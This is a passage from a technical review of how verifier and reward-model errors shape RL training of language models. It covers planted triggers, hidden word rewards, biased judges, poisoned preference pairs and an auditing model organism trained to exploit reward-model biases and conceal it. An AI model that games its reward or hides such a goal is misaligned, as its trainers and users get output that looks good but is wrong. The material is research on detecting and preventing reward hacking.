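**Systematic false negatives** mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected responses containing the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula, which both models often used, the policy first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic normally. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all the right ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing English but added repetitive words that interfered with the language detector. Both then improved, though later than in the other runs. The policy can recover this way only if the verifier accepts right answers written in some form.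 If a verifier rejects everything in one subject, the policy gets no useful signal there.

Learning plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. Giving an approximate answer is easier to learn than calculating exactly, so the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. With almost every response receiving a reward of 1, the reward was too saturated to guide further learning, even though the verifier had separated right answers from wrong ones at the start.

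The effect of rewarding a word depended on the word. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of an ordinary calculation and plateaued. Qwen's policy still found the right answer within 16 attempts for 90% of problems, nearly the same as after clean training. It had therefore kept most of its ability but had not become reliable. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote something like a program, followed by an invented output, and solved only 4% of problems within 16 attempts.

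The "python" result contradicts the prediction based on J. This verifier never rejected a right answer, so its J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not be negative. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change during training but hold that the sign of J still predicts whether accuracy will rise or fall at each moment. Under that rule, accuracy should have risen or stayed the same. The rule fails because it treats all wrong responses as equally likely to earn a reward.

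The policy can choose which kind of response to give. At the start, Qwen's calculations are right about a fifth of the time, so they get an average reward of 0.2, while a response with "python" always gets 1. Training therefore favours "python" over calculation, and accuracy falls towards that of the invented outputs. The same reasoning suggests that training should stop favouring "python" if its average reward is lower than that of calculation. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" rule apply only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100, and neither model collapsed fully. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the rule, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

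The main patterns held across three random seeds and in OLMo3-32B. They were similar with Dr. GRPO, except that the near-miss plateau began to decline slightly after about step 200.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage to predict which triggers lead to collapse. They take the responses that contain the trigger, calculate the advantage each would get from a perfect verifier, and average these advantages. Suppose one of four responses is right. Its true advantage is +1.73, and each wrong response has −0.58. A trigger that appears in the right response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of +0.58. A trigger that appears only in wrong responses has −0.58. The measure therefore shows whether the behaviour that accompanies the trigger is associated with correct answers.

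The researchers estimated this value and the frequency of many three-token phrases from 10,240 responses by the untrained model. They chose about 60 phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of responses and did a separate training run for each, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the main outcomes.

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
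|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in correct calculations |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in correct calculations |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | Calculates correctly without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, whether common or rare. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start and usually faded if they were rare. Egashira and colleagues attribute the fading to the true part of the reward, which does not reinforce rare phrases that accompany wrong answers. This explanation is incomplete, because the planted error still rewards the phrase whenever it appears. Correct calculation probably becomes common in the policy's outputs before the rare phrase does.

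Small differences between phrases can change the outcome. The phrases in the last two rows have almost equal conditional advantages, and one was only about twice as common as the other, yet one run ended near the clean result and the other near zero. Each phrase had only one run, and 18 runs reached a time limit before the planned 300 steps, so the boundary between fading and collapse is approximate.

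### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

A stricter verifier can do more harm than a lenient one. In the near-miss experiment, the verifier accepted answers up to the same distance above or below the correct one. Egashira and colleagues removed half of this range, so that the verifier accepted errors in only one direction. The stricter verifier made fewer mistakes on any given set of responses, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo.

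They attribute this to a pull towards overestimating or underestimating. If the right answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that cannot calculate exactly does best by aiming for 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 105 is safer, so the policy learns to aim too high.

A systematic error can also be hard to exploit. In an appendix, the researchers report on a verifier that accepted every response whose length fell within a set interval. Most of these runs were only delayed, and their false-positive rates stayed below 0.3. Wider intervals were easier to hit, and some raised the rate to about 0.5, with a result more like a plateau than a delay. An interval around 300 tokens did the most damage, because responses settle at about that length even in clean training. Hitting a fixed interval is harder than exploiting the length biases described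 earlier, where every additional token could raise the reward.

Whether a systematic error does harm also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect. But it was more vulnerable to the near-miss verifier. Its training collapsed instead of reaching a plateau at every tolerance above 0.01% of the right answer, probably because it could already produce approximate answers and better arithmetic would not have raised its reward.

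Errors can also interact. When the verifier rejected responses in English and rewarded those containing "Certainly", with the rejection taking priority, Qwen avoided the trigger by writing in Chinese, and its learning was only delayed. The same combination made OLMo collapse completely.

Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten was enough to turn plateaus into delays. When the trigger was "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the trigger remained in the policy's responses. Once every response contained it, the flawed verifier accepted them all and provided almost no training signal, so most of the remaining signal came from the steps that used the perfect verifier.

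### False positives against false negatives

Among systematic errors, false positives are more dangerous than false negatives because a policy can learn to earn reward with wrong answers. With a false negative, the policy can still earn reward by giving the right answer in another form.

The evidence is mixed on whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm. Rad and colleagues' runs with a J of 0.3 ended lower when most of the errors were false positives (14.6) than when most were false negatives (16.0). In the workshop study on GSM8K, accuracy fell faster as false negatives increased than as false positives did. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, OLMo scored 80.0% when half of the right answers were rejected and 87.4% when half of the wrong ones were accepted, while Qwen did slightly better when right answers were rejected.

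Rad and colleagues' formula suggests one reason for the disagreement. Suppose one verifier has 20% false positives and no false negatives, while another has 20% false negatives and no false positives. Both have a J of 0.8. On a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, the advantage gap between right and wrong responses in a large group is about 10 with perfect verdicts, 9 with the false negatives and only 2 with the false positives. False positives do more damage here because wrong responses are so common that those accepted by mistake far outnumber the right ones. On a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time, the two verifiers' figures swap, and false negatives do more damage.

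Random false positives should therefore matter most on hard problems and random false negatives on easy ones. Rad and colleagues' result fits this prediction, since even clean training ended at only 20.8. The result for OLMo also fits, since it reached 93.5% with clean verdicts, but the small difference for Qwen does not. Nobody has tested the explanation by varying difficulty.

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment with unequal false positive and false negative rates cannot settle the question. Each false positive made every response in a group pass, and each false negative made every response fail, so all the rewards in the group were equal and the policy learned nothing from it. Swapping the two rates therefore left the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the format penalty.

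Equal error rates can also produce different numbers of errors. If the policy gives 20 right and 80 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 20% produces 16 errors, but the same false-negative rate produces four. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* by keeping the total error constant while varying its kind. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic, adding controlled errors to correct rewards.

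Final performance rose as the errors shifted from false positives to false negatives. Tan and colleagues explain that a false negative weakens the reinforcement of right answers, while a false positive gives wrong answers positive advantages. They also varied how closely the reward matched the policy's majority answer, which self-rewarding methods often use as the answer key. Closer agreement helped when the majority answer was right and did harm when it was wrong.

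If five of eight responses give the same wrong answer and three are right, a majority vote gives the wrong ones a reward of 1 and the right ones 0. J is then −1 for this problem, the worst possible value, while it is +1 for a problem with a correct majority. Averaging over problems hides this difference. The update also makes the wrong answer more common, so the next vote favours it even more. When Tan and colleagues trained with self-rewarding methods, errors accumulated and drifted towards false positives. The controlled comparison covers only one small model and one kind of problem, so it is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

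### A convergence bound with a term for bias

A theoretical result by Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, separates bias from noise in any numerical reward. They train agents that write and run machine-learning experiments. Running each experiment is slow, so a language model predicts the score instead. They write the predicted score as

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

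The bias is the average error for a given response, which would remain if the model scored that response many times. The noise varies between scorings and averages to zero. If the bias never exceeds *B* in size, then after *T* training steps of size γ

expected gap to the best score ≤ (1 − γμ/4)^*T* × initial gap + O(*M*²*B*²) + O(γ*V*)

Here O(·) leaves out constant factors, *M* limits how strongly a response's log-probability can change with the parameters, and *V* is the variance of the estimated update, which grows with the noise. The first term vanishes with further training, and the last shrinks with smaller steps. The middle term doesn't depend on *T* or γ, so longer training or smaller steps can't remove it.

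The proof assumes that the gradient of the true objective changes smoothly, that γ is small enough, and that advantages are not divided by the standard deviation as they are in GRPO. Its most demanding assumption is that the squared gradient is always at least 2μ times the remaining gap to the best possible score, so training can stall only at that score. Language models can violate this assumption because a policy that almost never writes a right answer has a tiny gradient and a large gap, a problem that Razin and colleagues analyse.

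The result is also only an upper bound, so the bias term that remains in it doesn't mean that every bias lowers the final score. For example, shifting every response's reward by the same amount raises *B* but does no harm. Random flips also count as bias here, because a correct response that the verifier rejects 20% of the time scores 0.8 on average instead of 1. The bound therefore allows for permanent damage from random flips, while Rad and colleagues predict none. The two results are compatible, but the bound alone cannot show that systematic errors are worse than random ones.

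The accompanying experiment gives some support to the distinction. Yang and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters mostly on predicted scores, with real scores for about a tenth of the groups, and measured the agents' average percentile on data-science competition leaderboards. Correcting the bias with the real scores raised that average by 2.2 to 2.8 points, while reducing the influence of noise raised it by 0.9 to 1.7. The larger gain from correcting bias fits a bound in which smaller steps reduce the noise term but not the bias term, though the bias in these predictions may have been larger than the noise to begin with.

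## When does training pick up a bias planted in the reward?

A bias planted in the reward can have no effect on the policy for a whole training run. One of Egashira and colleagues' models never wrote "python", so it never received the reward planted for that word. Other planted biases come to dominate the policy's outputs within a few dozen steps. The speed depends partly on how often the policy already produces the rewarded feature and partly on what other reward it can earn.

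### A hidden reward for one word

The simplest experiments come from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training for language models, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct short writing tasks and scored each response with

reward = (1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × hidden score

The visible score measures how well the response follows the instructions. The hidden score is 1 if the response contains a chosen word and 0 otherwise, and *w* sets its weight. The prompt never mentions the hidden score. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 responses per batch.

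In one experiment, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest and set no further requirements. Each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

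For words above about 1%, Prime Intellect estimates that each doubling of the initial frequency saved three to five training steps. The company describes the relationship below 1% as flatter, but its figures are too irregular to support this. "Copper" was twice as common as "Tuesday" and was picked up at least 55 steps sooner, while "Ocean" was 1.5 times as common as "Copper" and was picked up one step sooner. The low frequencies are probably rough estimates, because all six match whole numbers of stories out of 640. "Tuesday" would have appeared in one story, "Copper" in two and "Ocean" in three.

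Random sampling explains much of the delay before training picked up "Tuesday". When 0.16% of stories contain the word, it appears in a batch of 128 only about once every five or six steps, and training cannot reinforce it in the other steps. Once the word became more common, its use grew much like that of the other words.

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes a bias safe. The experiment supports this for a word that appears in about one story in 600. It doesn't show what happens to a behaviour that the policy produces once in a million responses, which a run of this size would probably never sample.

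### Competition from the visible task

Prime Intellect then kept the hidden word the same ("silver") and varied the visible score. The prompt asked for a short text about the benefits of exercise, with requirements such as no commas, exactly five sentences and at least two uses of "energy". The runs differed in how many requirements counted and how the scorer combined them.

| Visible score | Its course during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
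|---|---|---|
| Must meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The policy adopted the word fastest when the visible score was out of reach and slowest when the policy could improve that score gradually. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between gradients. The policy learns only a little from each response, which is whether it scored above or below the group's average. Most of that information concerns the task if the responses differ in visible score, but if they all have the same visible score, their rewards differ only because of the hidden word, so the whole update goes towards learning it.

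GRPO could produce this effect because it enlarges whatever reward differences remain in a group. For example, suppose that *w* is 0.1 and one response in a group of eight contains "silver". If all eight have the same visible score, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to the word, its average advantage is only about +0.5.

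The explanation depends on some rescaling of this kind. The gradient of a sum of rewards is the sum of their gradients, so without rescaling, a visible score that varied widely would add noise but leave the average push towards "silver" unchanged. Prime Intellect describes the advantage only as a comparison with the group's average, so it is unclear whether the advantage was also divided by the standard deviation in these runs. The optimiser's scaling of updates could have a similar effect.

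Two attempts to discourage the word "silver" had the opposite result. In the first, the visible score included a ban on the letter "v", and the policy took up "silver" more readily than before. Prime Intellect attributes this to the ban making a high visible score harder to reach, since many ordinary words contain a "v". Also, a response that already breaks the ban loses no further points by including "silver".

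In the second, a system prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Its use of "silver" then rose sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without a system prompt. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the corresponding steps were 53 and 66. The company hypothesises that naming metals made related words more likely. With a third prompt, which allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, the smaller model adopted the word sooner (step 51), but the larger one did not adopt it within 100 steps. These inconsistent results may be partly due to chance.

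Prime Intellect published these small-scale results itself, alongside an offer of free computing credits for similar experiments, and does not mention repeating any run with a different random seed. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did repeat runs in *SimHack*, where they trained Qwen3 models on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited one. When they used the median of five runs to estimate the median of five more with identical settings, the estimate was off by 24% on average. The gap between 47 and 58 steps in Prime Intellect's table is about that size, so single runs cannot show that the difference is real. The gap between 38 and 77 is harder to attribute to chance, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

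### Biases planted in a judge

A rewarded word is easy to detect but unlike most of a real judge's preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted more realistic biases in a system they call CHERRL. One judge model scores each response against a rubric, and a second checks whether the response has a particular feature. The proxy reward is the first judge's score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The researchers separately track the first judge's score alone as the clean reward.

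The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions). Each run planted one of four biases in the reward. The lexical bias favoured particular wording, such as a closing "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias favoured blessings and reassuring farewells, the self-praise bias favoured claims that the answer met the user's needs, and the format bias favoured a rigid three-part structure.

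Wang and colleagues dated the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which the proxy reward had moved clearly above the clean reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. They applied 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. After the onset, the proxy reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The last column below gives the trained model's score on IFBench (an instruction-following test) for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench itself for the others.

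| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Before training | | | 31.7 |
| | None | | | 33.3 |
| | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| | Tone | No hacking | | |
| HealthBench | Before training | | | 42.8 |
| | None | | | 47.4 |
| | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
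| | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| | Format | No hacking | | |

The policy exploited six of the eight planted biases, and each lowered the test score compared with training on the clean reward. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. On both datasets, it emerged after step 450 and left the model scoring well below its level before training. The tone and lexical biases on HealthBench appeared early but erased only part of the gain from training.

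General tests did not always reveal the harm. The self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the clean reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge model in that test gives higher scores for the same features. Their clean reward also comes from a judge model, so it may be biased too, although it differed from human scores by only 0.095 on average on a 0-to-1 scale.

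### Does the bias accompany good answers?

The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of finding the rewarded feature in successful responses with the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones, over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. Wang and colleagues argue that features with a high ratio spread early because training reinforces them along with the successful responses. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, so it could not spread this way.

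The idea resembles Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage, but the evidence for it here is weak. There are six runs, and most of the pattern comes from the two self-praise runs. The researchers repeated two settings with different bonuses and concluded that the relationship held, but their figures contradict this. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79) but appeared later, at step 316 rather than 133. The order was also reversed with a bonus of 1.0. The comparison mixes two datasets, so it doesn't refute the idea, but the odds ratio alone poorly predicts when a bias appears.

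A larger bonus made both biases start moderately earlier. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the lexical bias from step 133 to step 70 and the onset of the format bias from step 316 to step 262. It did not make the format bias spread faster afterward, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses at every bonus size.

Wang and colleagues attribute that slow spread to the format being hard to produce. When they asked the untrained model directly for each feature, it produced the lexical one every time, the tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the three-part format only 66% of the time. Even after a policy discovers a bias, the rewarded feature may therefore spread slowly if the model has trouble producing it.

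The policy never exploited two of the biases. The researchers suggest that the features were too rare in those datasets and that longer training might have changed the result, but they did not test this. Rarity is a reasonable guess for blessings, which are probably uncommon in answers to formatting instructions. The self-praise runs looked harmless for more than 400 steps, so a short run without hacking is weak evidence that a bias is safe.

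### A hundred biased comparisons

Both studies add the bias directly to the reward. When a reward model is learned from preference data, the policy can exploit a flaw in that data only if the reward model picks it up first. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) followed a bias through both stages in *From Lists to Emojis*.

Researchers started with about 72,000 preference pairs and removed responses that contained bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and marked the formatted one as better. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on this mixture and measured how often each model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical response. An unbiased model would do so half the time.

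| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers the version with a list | Prefers the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

A share of 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, was enough to create most of the preference for lists, while the preference for bold text became strong only at about 500 pairs. So few pairs may have been enough because the researchers had removed the formatted responses, which left the planted pairs as nearly all the evidence about formatting. It might take more planted pairs to create the same preference in a dataset where lists sometimes lose.

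Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model trained with both kinds of planted pairs, 0.70% for bold text and 1.40% for lists. Best-of-N sampling was enough to exploit it. As N grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training starts from a model that rarely uses bold text. In offline DPO, this model writes five responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on those pairs. Iterative DPO splits the prompts into three rounds and draws new responses from the updated policy in each round. PPO also trains on the policy's current responses.

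| Training | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8 | 73.6 |

The comparison between offline and iterative DPO shows why fresh sampling matters when a feature starts out rare. Bold text started out about as rare as "Copper" in the forest stories, at 0.4% of responses, so only about one prompt in 50 had any bold text among its five responses. Offline DPO never samples new responses. In iterative DPO, every increase in bold text gives the reward model more bold responses to choose in the next round.

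The test scores do not show clear reward hacking. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose as formatting increased, even after correcting for length. But GPT-4 judges that test, so part of the rise may reflect the formatting itself. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo compared responses that were identical except for bold text, and it favoured the bold version in 80% of comparisons and the plain version in 1%. Scores on GSM8K, which depend on correct answers, rose slightly with DPO and fell by 3.3 points with PPO.

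These runs also don't isolate the effect of the planted pairs. In a separate experiment with another starting model, offline DPO amplified formatting even when the reward model was trained without the planted pairs. Some of the same researchers had earlier helped train a model using iterative DPO, with the same starting model as these runs but no planted pairs, and it used bold text in 41.5% of its responses. Its reward model was trained on a larger collection of ordinary preference data, which evidently contained enough bias to produce this effect.

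### Spread beyond the rewarded feature

A planted bias can change behaviour that earns no bonus. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12, and "river" and "whisper" by 10 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The company attributes this to the model moving from atmospheric fairy tales to more concrete adventure stories, where a weekday is less out of place. The update reinforces the whole story along with the rewarded word. Rewarding "copper" changed the other words very little, because a copper key or a copper-coloured leaf fits into almost any forest story. If this explanation is right, a bias that is harder to fit naturally into a story causes more side effects, but two words are too few to establish that.

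Anthropic's 2025 auditing study concerns a different kind of spread, from some reward-model biases to others. Its researchers trained a model to exploit such biases and conceal that it did so, then asked teams of auditors to discover its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later reproduced this training with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as one towards film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then used DPO to favour responses that exploited these biases, leaving out every example in which any of five held-out biases applied.

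After DPO, the model also exploited the held-out biases more often, although no training pair had rewarded it for doing so. Training the model to imitate high-scoring responses, without low-scoring ones for contrast, generalized less well to the held-out biases. The researchers also found an internal feature that became active both when the model exploited several of the biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests the model had learned something like a general tendency to do whatever reward models favour, though the feature also responds to unrelated technical text.

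The documents had already described the held-out biases to the model, so the experiment is evidence that a policy can extend exploitation to flaws it knows about. It doesn't show whether a policy would discover unfamiliar flaws in the same way. The reproduction also used DPO throughout, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues note that the original study combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

### Conditions for exploitation

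A policy can learn a planted bias from the reward alone only if it sometimes produces the rewarded feature. The feature's rarity delayed exploitation in the forest stories and may have prevented it in two CHERRL runs. But the initial frequency does not determine the onset by itself. In 325 runs on programming problems, Deng and colleagues found that hacking took longer to dominate some policies that had a higher initial rate of it. For the same policy, the timing also varied widely with the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the problems. Hacking dominated sooner when there were more responses per prompt or when the problems went from easy to hard. Using a simulator fitted to smaller runs, the researchers found orderings of the same problems that let training continue almost twice as long before hacking dominated.

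The feature must also vary within a group of responses. Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the point where use of "silver" rose sharply. This is expected, because the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is highest when half the responses earn it. The peak is of little use as an early warning, since a third to a half of the responses already contain the word by then.

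The studies disagree about the role of the intended task. In Prime Intellect's account, progress on the task competes with the bias and holds it back. In CHERRL's, progress can spread the bias if the feature tends to appear in good answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that allows for both. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and assume exact gradients. Let *c*, *e* and *r* be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. If *q* is the share of errors among accepted responses, that share grows exactly when

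(*e* − *c*) · (*c* − *r*) + *q* × |*e* − *c*|² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses, and negative if it favours correct responses over errors. The second term is never negative and grows with *q* if the directions stay the same, so errors can increase faster once they are common.

If a policy has one response of each kind and a separate logit for each, the first term is −1 and |*e* − *c*|² is 2. The condition then becomes *q* > 1/2, so the error gains on the correct response only if it is already the more common of the two. A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, which can make the first term positive and let a rare error gain on the correct response.

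This competition between errors and correct answers may also explain why Egashira and colleagues saw a phrase with an initial frequency of 5.9% fade, while "Tuesday" kept spreading from 0.16%. Their verifier accepted a response if it was correct or contained the phrase, so adding the phrase to a correct calculation did not increase the reward. Prime Intellect and CHERRL add a bonus to the task score, so the policy can increase its reward by following the bias however well it does the task. None of these studies compares the two kinds of reward with the same model and task.

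A policy can fail to exploit a flaw even when researchers want it to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes failed attempts to elicit hacking with direct reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

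## Can a reward model's flaws be judged before training?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on fixed responses, because finding its flaws through a full training run is expensive. Each test item has a prompt, one good response and one or more worse ones, and accuracy is how often the reward model gives the good response the highest score. This accuracy predicts a reward model's performance in best-of-N sampling fairly well, but its performance in reinforcement learning much less well.

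### What accuracy predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the widely used RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of its six domains (factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

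Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N by drawing 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They used 113 reward models to pick among these responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result of its picks. This is unsurprising, since both tasks consist mainly of picking the best of a few finished responses. Only the benchmark's Ties domain also depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, so the correlation is less informative about a choice between two good ones.

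The relationship between RewardBench 2 scores and policy performance was much weaker when the same policy was trained with PPO, using 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to about the DPO level. The benchmark could therefore screen out bad reward models but not rank the acceptable ones.

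Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this plateau. The largest drop occurred when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, yet reward models built on the Instruct version often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not eliminate the drop caused by different lineages, and other reward-model benchmarks were equally poor at predicting the PPO results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

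The experiment doesn't explain why lineage matters. A reward model from another lineage may be less accurate on the policy's responses, or it may separate them less clearly. The results may also understate the differences between the reward models, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run across several settings. If a policy improved and then collapsed, they would have reported its peak score.

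### Alike in selection, different in training

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, followed policies through PPO training and found differences that best-of-N had not shown. They trained three kinds of reward model on the same data, in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. The first learned the share of annotators who preferred each response, the second learned only the majority's choice, and the third predicted both a score and an uncertainty for each response. The "variance" in the title refers to this uncertainty, not to the spread of rewards across a policy's responses. The gold score came from a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, and the policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

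All three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N. Under PPO, the gold score soon fell with the second and third models, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, but it held up better with the first. Accuracy would also have been a misleading guide here. The first model had the lowest accuracy of the three on RewardBench (71.7%, compared with 75.9% and 73.2%) but the highest on another benchmark of human preferences (59.3%, compared with 57.1% and 57.7%).

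The second model's wide score gaps are one likely reason for its decline. A majority vote turns a three-to-two split into a clear win, so the model learns to score responses further apart. Wider gaps don't affect best-of-N, but in PPO they act like a weaker KL penalty unless the training code rescales the rewards. Fang and colleagues also trained reward models with additional labels that sorted individual responses into three rough quality classes. These models gave stable results throughout PPO. The evidence comes from one small policy and a simulated gold score, but it shows that a good best-of-N result doesn't guarantee safe training.

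Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) also claim that their more specialised benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench*, predicts training results. It tests whether reward models favour responses that suit a particular user. The benchmark's ranking of six reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their best-of-N results and 0.37 with their PPO results. These correlations are higher than those for two earlier personalised benchmarks, but with only six models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

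### Errors that harm, errors that don't matter and errors that help

Accuracy also counts all ranking mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) show that the effect of a mistake depends on which responses the policy is likely to write. They analyse a simplified policy with one prompt, a finite set of responses and exact gradients, and sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

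| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad response that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A response other than the best gets a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign |
| A very unlikely response gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited training time |
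| A mediocre response that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The benign cases follow from how policy gradient works. When each response has its own logit, that logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage over the average reward. A response that scores below the average loses probability, so it makes little difference how far below the error puts it. The exception is the best response, because the policy should be learning to write it. An unlikely response has little influence because its low probability keeps its logit's rate of change small. However, Shang and colleagues can guarantee this only if the response's initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. The guarantee is therefore consistent with Prime Intellect's experiment, in which the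 initially rare word "Tuesday" spread.

The beneficial case is less intuitive. A mediocre response that the policy often writes can gain probability faster than an excellent one that it rarely writes, even though the mediocre response has a smaller advantage. As the mediocre response takes over, it raises the average reward, which shrinks the excellent response's advantage. The excellent response's probability may then fall so low that the policy almost never learns from it.

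This invented example uses the rewards from a demonstration by Shang and colleagues. The best response has a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%. The other 79 responses are bad, each with a reward of −1 and a probability of 1%. The average reward is −0.62, so the best response has an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one 1.42. A response's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response's logit therefore rises over 17 times as fast.

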